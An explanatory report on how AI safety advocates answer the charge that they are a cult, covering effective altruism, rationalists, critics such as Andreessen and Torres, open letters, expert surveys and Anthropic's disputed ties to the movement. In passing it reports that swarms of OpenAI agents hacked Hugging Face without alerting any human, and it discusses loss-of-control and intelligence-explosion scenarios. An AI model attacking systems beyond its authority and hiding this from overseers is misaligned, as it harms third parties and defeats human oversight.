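# How AI safety advocates answer the charge that they are a cult

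## What is the cult charge, and what would count as answering it?

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. This report covers the part that deals with the risk that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and cause a disaster as large as human extinction. Researchers call extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, an existential risk. People who warn about existential risk have met many objections to their arguments, and they have also been accused of belonging to a cult. Investors have made this accusation, and so have researchers who study AI's present harms. US officials have made it since September 2026, when a White House memo, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), attacked the neighbouring movement of effective altruism as globalist and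 cultish.

Arguments about AI do little to answer the cult charge, because accusers treat those arguments as evidence of cult thinking. Advocates have therefore tried other responses. To judge whether they worked, we first need to know who is being accused and of what.

### Who the accused are

Effective altruism (EA) is a loose movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. In an October 2026 explainer, AFP traced it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which rates charities by results. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to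 give at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes are now global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risks, including AI.

Longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live far in the future is a key moral priority, developed within effective altruism and explains much of that movement's interest in AI. If the future could hold trillions of people, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction looks enormously valuable. The rationalists are a separate community that formed online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. According to AFP, rationalists and effective altruists share many members and ideas.

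An AI safety advocate need not belong to any of these. Schneier on Security (2023) counted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, among the AI safety people, and described only some of the tech elite who amplify their warnings as moved by effective altruism. Conversely, a donor who buys malaria nets on GiveWell's advice may have no opinion on AI. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* suggests that effective altruists mostly provide the money while "safetyists" do the research and campaigning. The line is blurry in practice. The same guide lists Yudkowsky as a well-known effective altruist, although AFP puts him at the centre of the neighbouring movement. It also counts Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as aligned with effective altruism, although Amodei says he is not part of it. If even reporters who are trying to be careful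 disagree about who belongs, an accusation against "the cult" will include a fair number of people who never joined anything.

### How the charge spread in 2023

Some of the criticism behind the charge predates the use of the word "cult". In December 2022 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of AI's present harms, argued in Wired that effective altruists were steering AI research in the name of safety, and called their influence alarming (*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*). FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had collapsed a month earlier. Bankman-Fried, who is now in prison for fraud, had been one of the movement's largest donors.

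Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made the best-known version of the charge in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published on 6 June 2023. He divided the people who want AI regulated into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the fear, and then questioned the motives of both. He suggested that some builders of AI exaggerate its danger to magnify their own importance, and that some safety experts are paid to be doomers ("doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity). He also wrote that "AI risk" as a whole had become a Californian type of cult, with the marks of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation that a devout few will bring about or survive. To support this, he copied a definition from Wikipedia and inserted AI terms in square brackets. With enough substitutions,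 the definition would also fit much of Andreessen's own essay, where he argues that AI makes everything people care about better and that developing it is a moral obligation.

Marc Andreessen later said he wrote the piece because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

The philosopher Émile Torres also used the word "cult", but came from the opposite side. Torres had defended longtermism for about a decade before turning against it. In 2023, Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of futurist beliefs that includes rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. That year, in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres concluded that the movement "operates like a cult". Torres cited leaders with a devoted following, talk of violence, threats that Torres had received,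 and a critique of effective altruism that about ten of its members published anonymously because they feared for their careers and funding.

The charge reached news reporting in December 2023, when Politico's Brendan Bordelon covered effective altruists' influence over AI policy in Washington. *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult* (Bordelon 2023) introduced the movement as one that people increasingly called a cult. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Politico's reporting from the same month, attributed the view to "some observers". About six months after an investor made the charge in a polemic, Politico was repeating it as background without naming the investor.

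### Five claims in one word

The word "cult" combines at least five accusations: that the belief is apocalyptic faith rather than science, that the group is closed and thinks alike, that it hides its ties and money, that its followers are extreme, and that it distracts from real harms. Some of these can be true while others are false. An insular group, for example, could still be right. The evidence for each accusation also differs a lot.

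**Faith.** Andreessen asked people worried about AI what their testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. An essay from Just Tech, a project of the Social Science Research Council, makes a more scholarly case by comparing AI doom to religious prophecy. In its account, both move from a warning to a time of trials that leaves the worthy, then to a crisis in which survival is at stake, and finally to an intervention that saves or judges. The resemblance is real but proves little, since a warning about nuclear war can follow the same stages. The charge of faith does have some basis, because nobody can test human extinction by experiment and estimates of its likelihood therefore rest on judgement.

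But parts of the belief were testable, and some of those have held up. The Economist, in a leader reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, called effective altruists' record of predicting rapid AI progress impressive and noted that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios they blogged about years ago. In July 2026 swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. The hack is evidence of a small-scale loss of control, but it doesn't show that a larger one would kill everyone, so Andreessen's question still applies to that claim.

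A writer at Talking Points Memo finds the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism absurd, and is uneasy that so many doomers come from that world, but refuses to conclude from this that AI is fine.

The charge that AI safety advocates are a closed group of like-minded people has more basis than they tend to like. Many rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area share group houses, and some raise children together. Huet (2023), in *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE*, described a web of shared "thinking, funding, living, zealotry—and alleged abuse". The leading figures are close. AFP noted that Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky used to share a home, and Karnofsky is married to Dario's sister Daniela, an Anthropic co-founder. According to Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a summary of a Washington Post investigation, a recruiter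 told a candidate rejected by Anthropic that the culture interview was a sort of test of readiness to join the cult. This is one second-hand remark about one company, and it may have been a joke.

Shared houses and forums show that there is a subculture, but not that its members agree. They plainly disagree on the main practical question. Yudkowsky wants AI development banned, while effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic, which are racing to build AI. Brown Political Review found that the field had no united front on policy and that one of its main funders backed people of varied politics. The forums are also public, which would be unusual for a closed group. The anonymous critique that Torres cites supports both sides, since its signatories were afraid but published it anyway.

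**Hidden ties and money.** Advocates do share funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, a critical article in Techdirt, puts total funding from effective altruist organisations since 2014 at half a billion dollars.

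The charge of secrecy is weaker, because much of the evidence about funding is public. Techdirt's total came from the funders' own websites and public donation databases. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an "investigation" of October 2026, relied heavily on disclosed donors, political contributions and accounts on the EA Forum. Still, people who hear a grantee's advice may not know about a grant, even if it is listed in a public database. Fast Company made roughly this complaint in 2023 about a widely signed 22-word statement on extinction risk, saying that effective altruists had mostly funded the organisation behind it and that readers had to dig to find this out. This supports a charge of poor disclosure to the people receiving the advice, which is much weaker than a charge of conspiracy. A donor's wealth also doesn't settle whether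 the donor is right, as Adelstein, a supporter of effective altruism, pointed out to Fortune (2025).

As evidence of extreme followers, the accusers mostly cite Yudkowsky. In 2023 he proposed in Time an international treaty backed by military strikes, even at the risk of nuclear war. When someone asked how many people could die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks), he answered that enough survivors should remain to rebuild the population. He denies ever calling for individual terrorism. Torres also cites the minutes of a 2022 workshop in Berkeley at which someone suggested killing AI researchers, but concedes that it isn't clear how serious the participants were.

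Torres takes a deeper worry about the reasoning from Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar broadly sympathetic to longtermism. Suppose the CIA knows that somewhere in Germany a madman has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. Killing everyone in Germany would stop him, but about 80 million people would die. A president who simply multiplies the probability by the number of future lives will order the killing if the future is expected to hold more than about 80 trillion people, because a millionth of 80 trillion is 80 million. Häggström offered this as a reason not to let politicians take such sums literally. The danger in the arithmetic is real, but most advocates request much more ordinary things. In September 2026, for example, Amodei asked for outside evaluators, coordination between companies and international cooperation.

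**Distraction.** AI ethics critics, who concentrate on present harms such as bias and exploitation, often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a milder objection. It accepts that long-term risks deserve thought but objects that longtermists and effective altruists receive outsized resources. Funding lends this objection some support, but shifts in attention are harder to measure. The distraction charge is also the least connected to the word "cult", since an open, sober group of scientists could distract from present harms just as well.

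Advocates' answers line up with the claims roughly as follows.

| Claim | Answers | How they are meant to work |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic faith | Naming eminent scientists who share the worry | People who built the technology are hard to dismiss as a sect |
| Closed and alike | Public debates, criticism contests, joint studies with sceptics | Closed groups don't reward dissent |
| Hidden ties and money | Publishing funders; stating that one is not an effective altruist | Leaves nothing to expose, or no tie to hide |
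| Extreme followers | Professional policy language; distance from the most alarming voices; rejecting or adopting "doomer" | Shows officials someone they can work with, or takes the sting from the name |
| Distraction | Treating present and future harms as one problem | Removes the choice between them |

Two replies don't fit any row of the table. One is ridicule, as when Adelstein told Fortune that he would like to see the cult that is devoted to altruism and saving lives. The other is the counter-accusation that the people racing to build AGI are the true believers.

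### Four tests

An answer might work on the accusers, on reporters, on the public or on lawmakers, and these need separate tests.

The hardest test of an answer is whether accusers drop the label, and by late 2026 the committed ones had not. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, from September, calls the movement a secular cult, and in November Wilcox (2026) was still using the word for Anthropic in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*. This test is probably also the least informative, because some accusers have a stake in the outcome. Andreessen, for example, co-founded a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want AI regulated.

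When neutral reporters repeat the charge, it matters whether they adopt the word "cult" or attribute it to critics. The Economist reported the accusation of cultishness but called it too crude. The Swedish news service Omni put the Swedish word for cult in its headline, *Amodeis ”sekt”*, though in quotation marks. Repeating the word isn't always hostile. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* used it partly as praise for a productive company.

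Polls on fear of AI don't measure whether the public believes the cult charge, since a person can fear AI and still think its loudest critics are cranks. View counts don't measure it either. The AI researcher Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views, according to AFP, but a view can come from someone who admires the warning or someone who mocks it.

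One test is whether lawmakers still listen to AI safety advocates. In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced separate AI safety bills on the same day, which suggests that some do. But the bills came two days after the Hugging Face attack was disclosed, so the attack, rather than the advocates, may have persuaded them. Both men had also taken donations from Anthropic.

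The tests differ because the audiences want different things. A famous scientist can be the credible adviser a lawmaker wants, but someone who already believes the charge sees the same scientist as a recruit. When Bengio wrote about rogue AI in May 2023, Gebru said he had fully aligned himself with the TESCREAL bundle, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). Sober policy language may help advocates get meetings in Congress, but The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* treats it as a disguise for activists posing as "mere neutral experts". *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a 2024 opinion piece in The Daily Beast, treats many people's reluctance to call themselves effective altruists as a reason to look for other signs of membership.

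Reporters differ from other audiences because answering the charge gives them a reason to print it. In November 2026, leaders of effective altruist organisations told AFP that they wanted to open up and explain themselves better. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) gave them room to do so, but it also opened with "accusations of cult-like behavior" and repeated the New York Post's phrase "wacky cult" to readers who may never have seen it.

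## Does pointing to Turing laureates and other eminent scientists answer the charge?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Both think advanced AI could cause human extinction. When someone calls that worry the belief of a Bay Area cult, the quickest reply is to mention these two. A belief held by leading experts isn't fringe, and few experts are more established than the people who helped invent the technology.

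Pointing to eminent scientists answers the charge only if two conditions hold. The scientists must have reached their view independently of the accused group, or they are just its most famous members. They must also hold the view the accusers object to, not a milder one that could be described in the same words.

### Five appeals to eminence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wrote the first widely signed statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In 22 words, the signatories ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The organisers explained in a preamble, reprinted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. Researchers who worry in private may keep quiet for fear of looking like cranks, and a public list lets them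 see that others worry too.

Hundreds of people signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. It kept the text short to avoid disagreement among signatories, according to a news report carried by TechYes. The sentence gives no probability, date or policy, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it beside someone who expects to die. The list is therefore good evidence that the worry had spread beyond one subculture, but it gives little support to any particular version of that worry. The company heads also had a commercial motive, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) immediately asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

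On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published a firmer statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. More than 700 people signed on the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too, but the three company heads from 2023 did not.

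The organisers gained public figures instead, from Prince Harry to the singer Grimes. That range is a decent answer to the claim that advocates are a closed group who think alike, since few sects could recruit both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. It does less to show that the belief is scientific. Even Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, a Nobel laureate, second in its headline.

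The International AI Safety Report is more like a scientific review than a petition. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and over 30 countries and international organisations back it. Bengio chairs it, and the second edition came out in February 2026. Its contributors, more than a hundred experts, set out the evidence on AI's risks, including loss of control, and record where experts disagree, but recommend no particular policy. Advocates can't cite the report as evidence that all its contributors think AI will kill everyone, but it does show that many governments treat loss of control as an open scientific question. That makes it harder to argue that only a cult takes the risk seriously.

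Large numbers of AI company staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter released on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gave the launch-day count as 1,134, all of them employees of companies building frontier models, including Dario Amodei. By early August the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) put the figure at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Although the letter's request was fairly mild, the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and said it raised his hope that "we will manage to not die".

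The fifth appeal, on 28 September 2026, was a research paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026). Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark are among its authors. The paper notes that only thousands of people do frontier AI research today. Companies can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel, so a system able to do that research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those would help build better systems, which would do still more research, and years of progress might fit into months. As early evidence, the paper cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

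According to Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, they call such an explosion far from certain and list what could prevent it, such as limited computing power, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns. Of the five appeals, this one best answers the charge of faith. Marc Andreessen had asked what would falsify the worry, and this argument can be checked against measurable quantities. If the automated share of research stalls, or keeps rising while progress fails to speed up, the argument is seriously weakened.

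The last step, from superhuman AI to humanity permanently losing control, is as hard to test as ever. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, reported that the authors name extinction as the extreme case. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objects to extinction claims because they are hard to test. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she argued that science requires falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". In the same article, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubted a popular scenario involving a lethal virus. He compared building one to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. Pointing to Hinton's signature answers neither objection,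 because both concern the argument itself.

### Sorting the names

The phrase "eminent scientists" covers quite different people. The Future of Life Institute named 19 people when it described who had signed its 2025 statement. Four are AI scientists (Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao) and two are AI company executives. The other thirteen, such as the singer Kate Bush and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, are known for something else. The table sorts the people behind the staff letter and the September paper in the same way, by the posts that organisers and reporters give for each person. For the paper, it includes only the 12 of 22 authors named on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website.

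| | AI scientists outside the companies | People at AI companies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 (19 names) | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 (launch day) | 0 | 1,134 | 0 |
| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 (12 names) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The organisers picked the 19 for their fame, so we can't infer anything about the other 65,000 or so from the proportions. Still, the first column matters most for this reply, because those people know the technology and don't earn a salary from selling it. It has seven entries but only five people, since Hinton and Bengio each appear twice.

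Company staff probably know the newest systems better than anyone, but accusers already suspect them, either as members of the cult (the charge against Anthropic) or as people who profit from fear (Andreessen's "Bootleggers"). The people in the last column add breadth, but some have ties to the movement. Hilary Greaves, one of the September authors, is an Oxford philosopher who has defended longtermism.

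### LeCun, and everyone else in the field

The third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, Yann LeCun, disagrees with the other two. HotNews' *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* noted that he had no part in the September paper. For years he has argued that fears of AI wiping out humanity are misplaced, that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build safe objectives into the systems that do. Financial interests don't settle who is right, since LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta and now runs an AI start-up. Anyone who dismisses worried scientists because of their employers would have to dismiss him too.

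LeCun's dissent rules out the claim that the experts agree. It is much weaker evidence for the cult charge, because two laureates arguing with a third looks like an ordinary scientific dispute. Still, three people are a tiny sample, and either side can support its case by choosing which laureate to quote.

The largest attempt to survey the field more systematically is a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016. The fourth round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 and reports answers collected in December 2024. The team asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. Across three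 versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

If those figures are roughly right, believing in serious risk is common among people who publish AI research. But the figures don't support the stronger belief that many accusers have in mind. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that the most likely outcome is the death of everyone on Earth. Just under three quarters of the survey's respondents put the risk below 25%, even though the question covered more than extinction.

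There is good reason for caution about the numbers because only 10% of the people invited replied. Grace's team emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI. In the most extreme case, where everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, the 760 or so respondents who gave 10% or more would make up just under 4% of the people invited. That is surely too pessimistic, but it shows how much depends on the people who didn't reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a check for participation bias in the 2023 round, but such a check can only compare groups on what the team already knows about them, which doesn't include how worried the non-respondents were.

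The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and of every occupation being automated by 2098. If two similar-sounding questions can produce answers 56 years apart, a 10% chance of catastrophe is a rough indication at best. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method against what Grace regards as misunderstandings. A determined accuser would still attack AI Impacts itself, since it also runs a blog with posts such as "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes".

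Other surveys give a more mixed picture. Portfolio cites one of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their main concern. This and the earlier results can both be true, because a researcher can think a catastrophe quite possible and still worry mostly about something else. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarised a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, who split between high estimates of the risk, low estimates and a refusal to estimate it at all. The highest figures, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. They may have examined the question more closely than others did, or they may have persuaded one another, and the poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

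That uncertainty also affects how much eminence should count. Skill at building neural networks isn't obviously skill at forecasting extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Advocates can take this to mean that the doubters haven't heard the arguments. Accusers can answer that people who immerse themselves in any doctrine tend to end up believing it. Hinton and Bengio are useful to advocates partly because that explanation fits them badly, since they were famous long before they began to worry about AI.

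### Who organises the letters

Critics also reply that famous signatories make a belief respectable but not independent, because advocacy groups write the texts and collect the names. They are largely right about the organising. The Center for AI Safety wrote the 2023 sentence, and Fast Company complained that effective altruists had mostly funded the Center. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. Reporters quickly recognised the organisers, as in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the language of the staff letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), while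 the Stanford Review claims that effective altruists were behind the letter.

But somebody has to organise any joint letter. Bertrand Russell, a campaigner, drafted the 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein signed, and few people conclude that Einstein got his fear of the bomb from Russell. Organisers do control the wording and the invitations, and they don't publish the names of people who said no, so readers can't tell whether 700 signatories came from 800 invitations or 20,000. Despite its low response rate, the AI Impacts survey is better evidence on this point, because its results include the doubters.

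The strongest counter-reply rests on the records of Hinton and Bengio, who built their reputations over decades of work on neural networks, most of it before effective altruism existed. Hinton left Google in 2023 and, as Fortune (2026) recounts, said he regretted his life's work. Since then his warnings have moved in a direction longtermism would not predict, and they sound more like the AI ethics critics than like William MacAskill. By 2025 he was saying that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers" and blaming the economic system.

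Bengio's case is less clear-cut because LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to work on safer AI, got early money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, among others. The money came two years after he began to warn about extinction, so it can't explain why he started. Accusers can still cite it as a tie, although Gebru had placed him in the TESCREAL bundle before he received the money.

The reply gets weaker as advocates count more people as eminent scientists. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano as saying that "most people could die". Christiano is a respected researcher, but he has published on the rationalists' forums for years and wrote an influential AI safety paper with Dario Amodei in 2016, so someone who suspects a closed circle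 would see him as part of it.

Some journalists now report that concern about AI has spread beyond its early advocates. In July 2026 Axios wrote that the cause had passed from sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres to the co-founders and chief scientists of the leading companies. In November Sandle (2026) wrote in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that unease was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". The eminent scientists can't be the only reason for this change, because OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

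US officials, by contrast, took up the cult charge in September 2026, more than three years after Hinton and Bengio began signing statements. The White House memo attacked effective altruism, a movement neither scientist came from, so officials didn't need to call either man a cultist. Pointing to Hinton defends the belief that AI could be catastrophic, but accusers can still attack the people who organise and fund AI safety work.

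## Why do AI companies and groups say they are not effective altruist, and are they believed?

Organisations that fund AI safety work or employ its researchers can say they aren't effective altruist, which is a simpler reply to the cult charge than pointing to Geoffrey Hinton. The denial is meant to break the connection that the charge depends on. If Anthropic isn't part of effective altruism, nothing odd or discreditable about the movement counts against the company.

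Denying a link to effective altruism is risky because outsiders can check the claim. If they find a tie that the speaker denied or played down, an accuser can ask why anyone would hide it, without having to show that effective altruism is a cult.

### What FTX did to the name

Before November 2022, effective altruism could be good for a company's image. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts that Sam Bankman-Fried talked about it constantly and said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. Effective altruists call this "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary, on the theory that the money will do more good than working for a charity would.

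Then FTX collapsed, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Plenty of charities have survived a crooked donor. This one did unusual damage because he had justified his pursuit of money with the movement's own advice, so critics could ask whether the habit of adding up good consequences had made it easier to take customers' deposits. Some nonprofits had also counted on grants from his Future Fund that never came, and others faced demands to return money, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

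Effective altruism's reputation suffered again in November 2023, at least in the technology industry. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, who returned within days, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruists on the board. Effective altruists have disputed this, pointing out that Adam D'Angelo, who isn't known as one of them, also voted to fire Altman, and that the board's complaint was about Altman's honesty. Others reply that by the time Altman returned, both sides were treating the fight as a referendum on the movement.

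It's harder to say how much using the name hurts anyone. One effective altruist guessed in 2025 that even in tech only about 20% of people recognised it, and that most of those gave it little thought. If so, evasive answers offered little protection and drew attention to the subject. But this guess came before September 2026, when a memo by a political adviser to Donald Trump that attacked the movement began to circulate in the White House.

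Anthropic had more reason than most to worry. Bankman-Fried had been an early investor in the company through FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes.

### Anthropic's denials and its ties

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired for a March 2025 article that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and didn't identify with "that terminology", and that her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization". According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, Dario Amodei has also insisted in press interviews that he isn't a member of the movement.

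Anthropic's documented ties to effective altruism begin with charitable giving. Dario Amodei took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge in 2010, as a graduate student, and is still number 43 on its public list, according to Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*. He wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and publicly explained how he had allocated a $10,000 gift to VillageReach, which works on access to vaccines. Daniela Amodei said on a podcast that he had been a GiveWell fan since about 2007 or 2008, which is when GiveWell started. Askell was the 67th person to take the pledge, and two other Anthropic co-founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, are also on the list.

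These early signatures are weaker evidence about the signers' views on AI than accusers assume. Giving What We Can's pledge concerned poverty in developing countries until 2014, when the group broadened it to improving the lives of others, as Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) explains. Dario Amodei signed before the change, so he was pledging to help the world's poor. His signature is good evidence that he once shared the movement's approach to charity, but it does little to show that he got his fear of AI from it.

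Other ties were more recent and more directly related to AI. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in January 2025, two months before the Wired article. Dario Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions years earlier. Three of the movement's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, were early investors in Anthropic.

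The tie that fits worst with the word "outdated" is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission. The trust had three members at the time of the Wired article:

- Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and a former managing director of GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell had long supported.

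One defender of Anthropic objected that Bahl had worked in global health since before effective altruism existed, and that a charity with Catholic donors isn't necessarily Catholic. He then conceded that the link to effective altruism was stronger than he had thought, because Open Philanthropy seemed to have been Evidence Action's main funder for years.

The trust is also weaker than its critics tend to suppose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reviewed the documents for the company's stock market listing and found that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The choice of trustees is evidence of whom the founders trusted, but it doesn't show that effective altruists control the company.

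The Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees who had taken the 10% pledge, according to Infobae, and the Financial Times counted more than 60, according to Dagens PS. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed in November 2026, WFTV reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Even if none of the 60 had left, they would be little more than 1% of the staff. Plenty of effective altruists never take the pledge, so their share of the staff is surely higher, but Askell's description is fairly accurate for a typical employee in 2026.

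It is much less accurate for the people in charge. Three of the seven founders took the pledge, and a fourth, Ben Mann, explained on his blog in 2019 why he had come to consider himself an effective altruist. The company also recruits within the movement. Nearly 30 of its employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, according to Transformer. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

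All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the listing price. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei criticised wealthy people who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, and cited the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV, as examples of giving that works (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*). Such a promise is weak evidence that someone is an effective altruist, since Andrew Carnegie gave away most of his fortune without being one. The promise isn't legally binding, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026).

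### False, or true and misleading?

Effective altruists were among the first to object to the Wired remarks. Some called the remarks lies, a stronger charge than the evidence supports, so each remark should be judged separately.

Daniela Amodei's statement that she doesn't identify with the terminology of effective altruism is probably true. Neither she nor her brother Dario has ever publicly adopted the label, and she is the best judge of what she identifies with.

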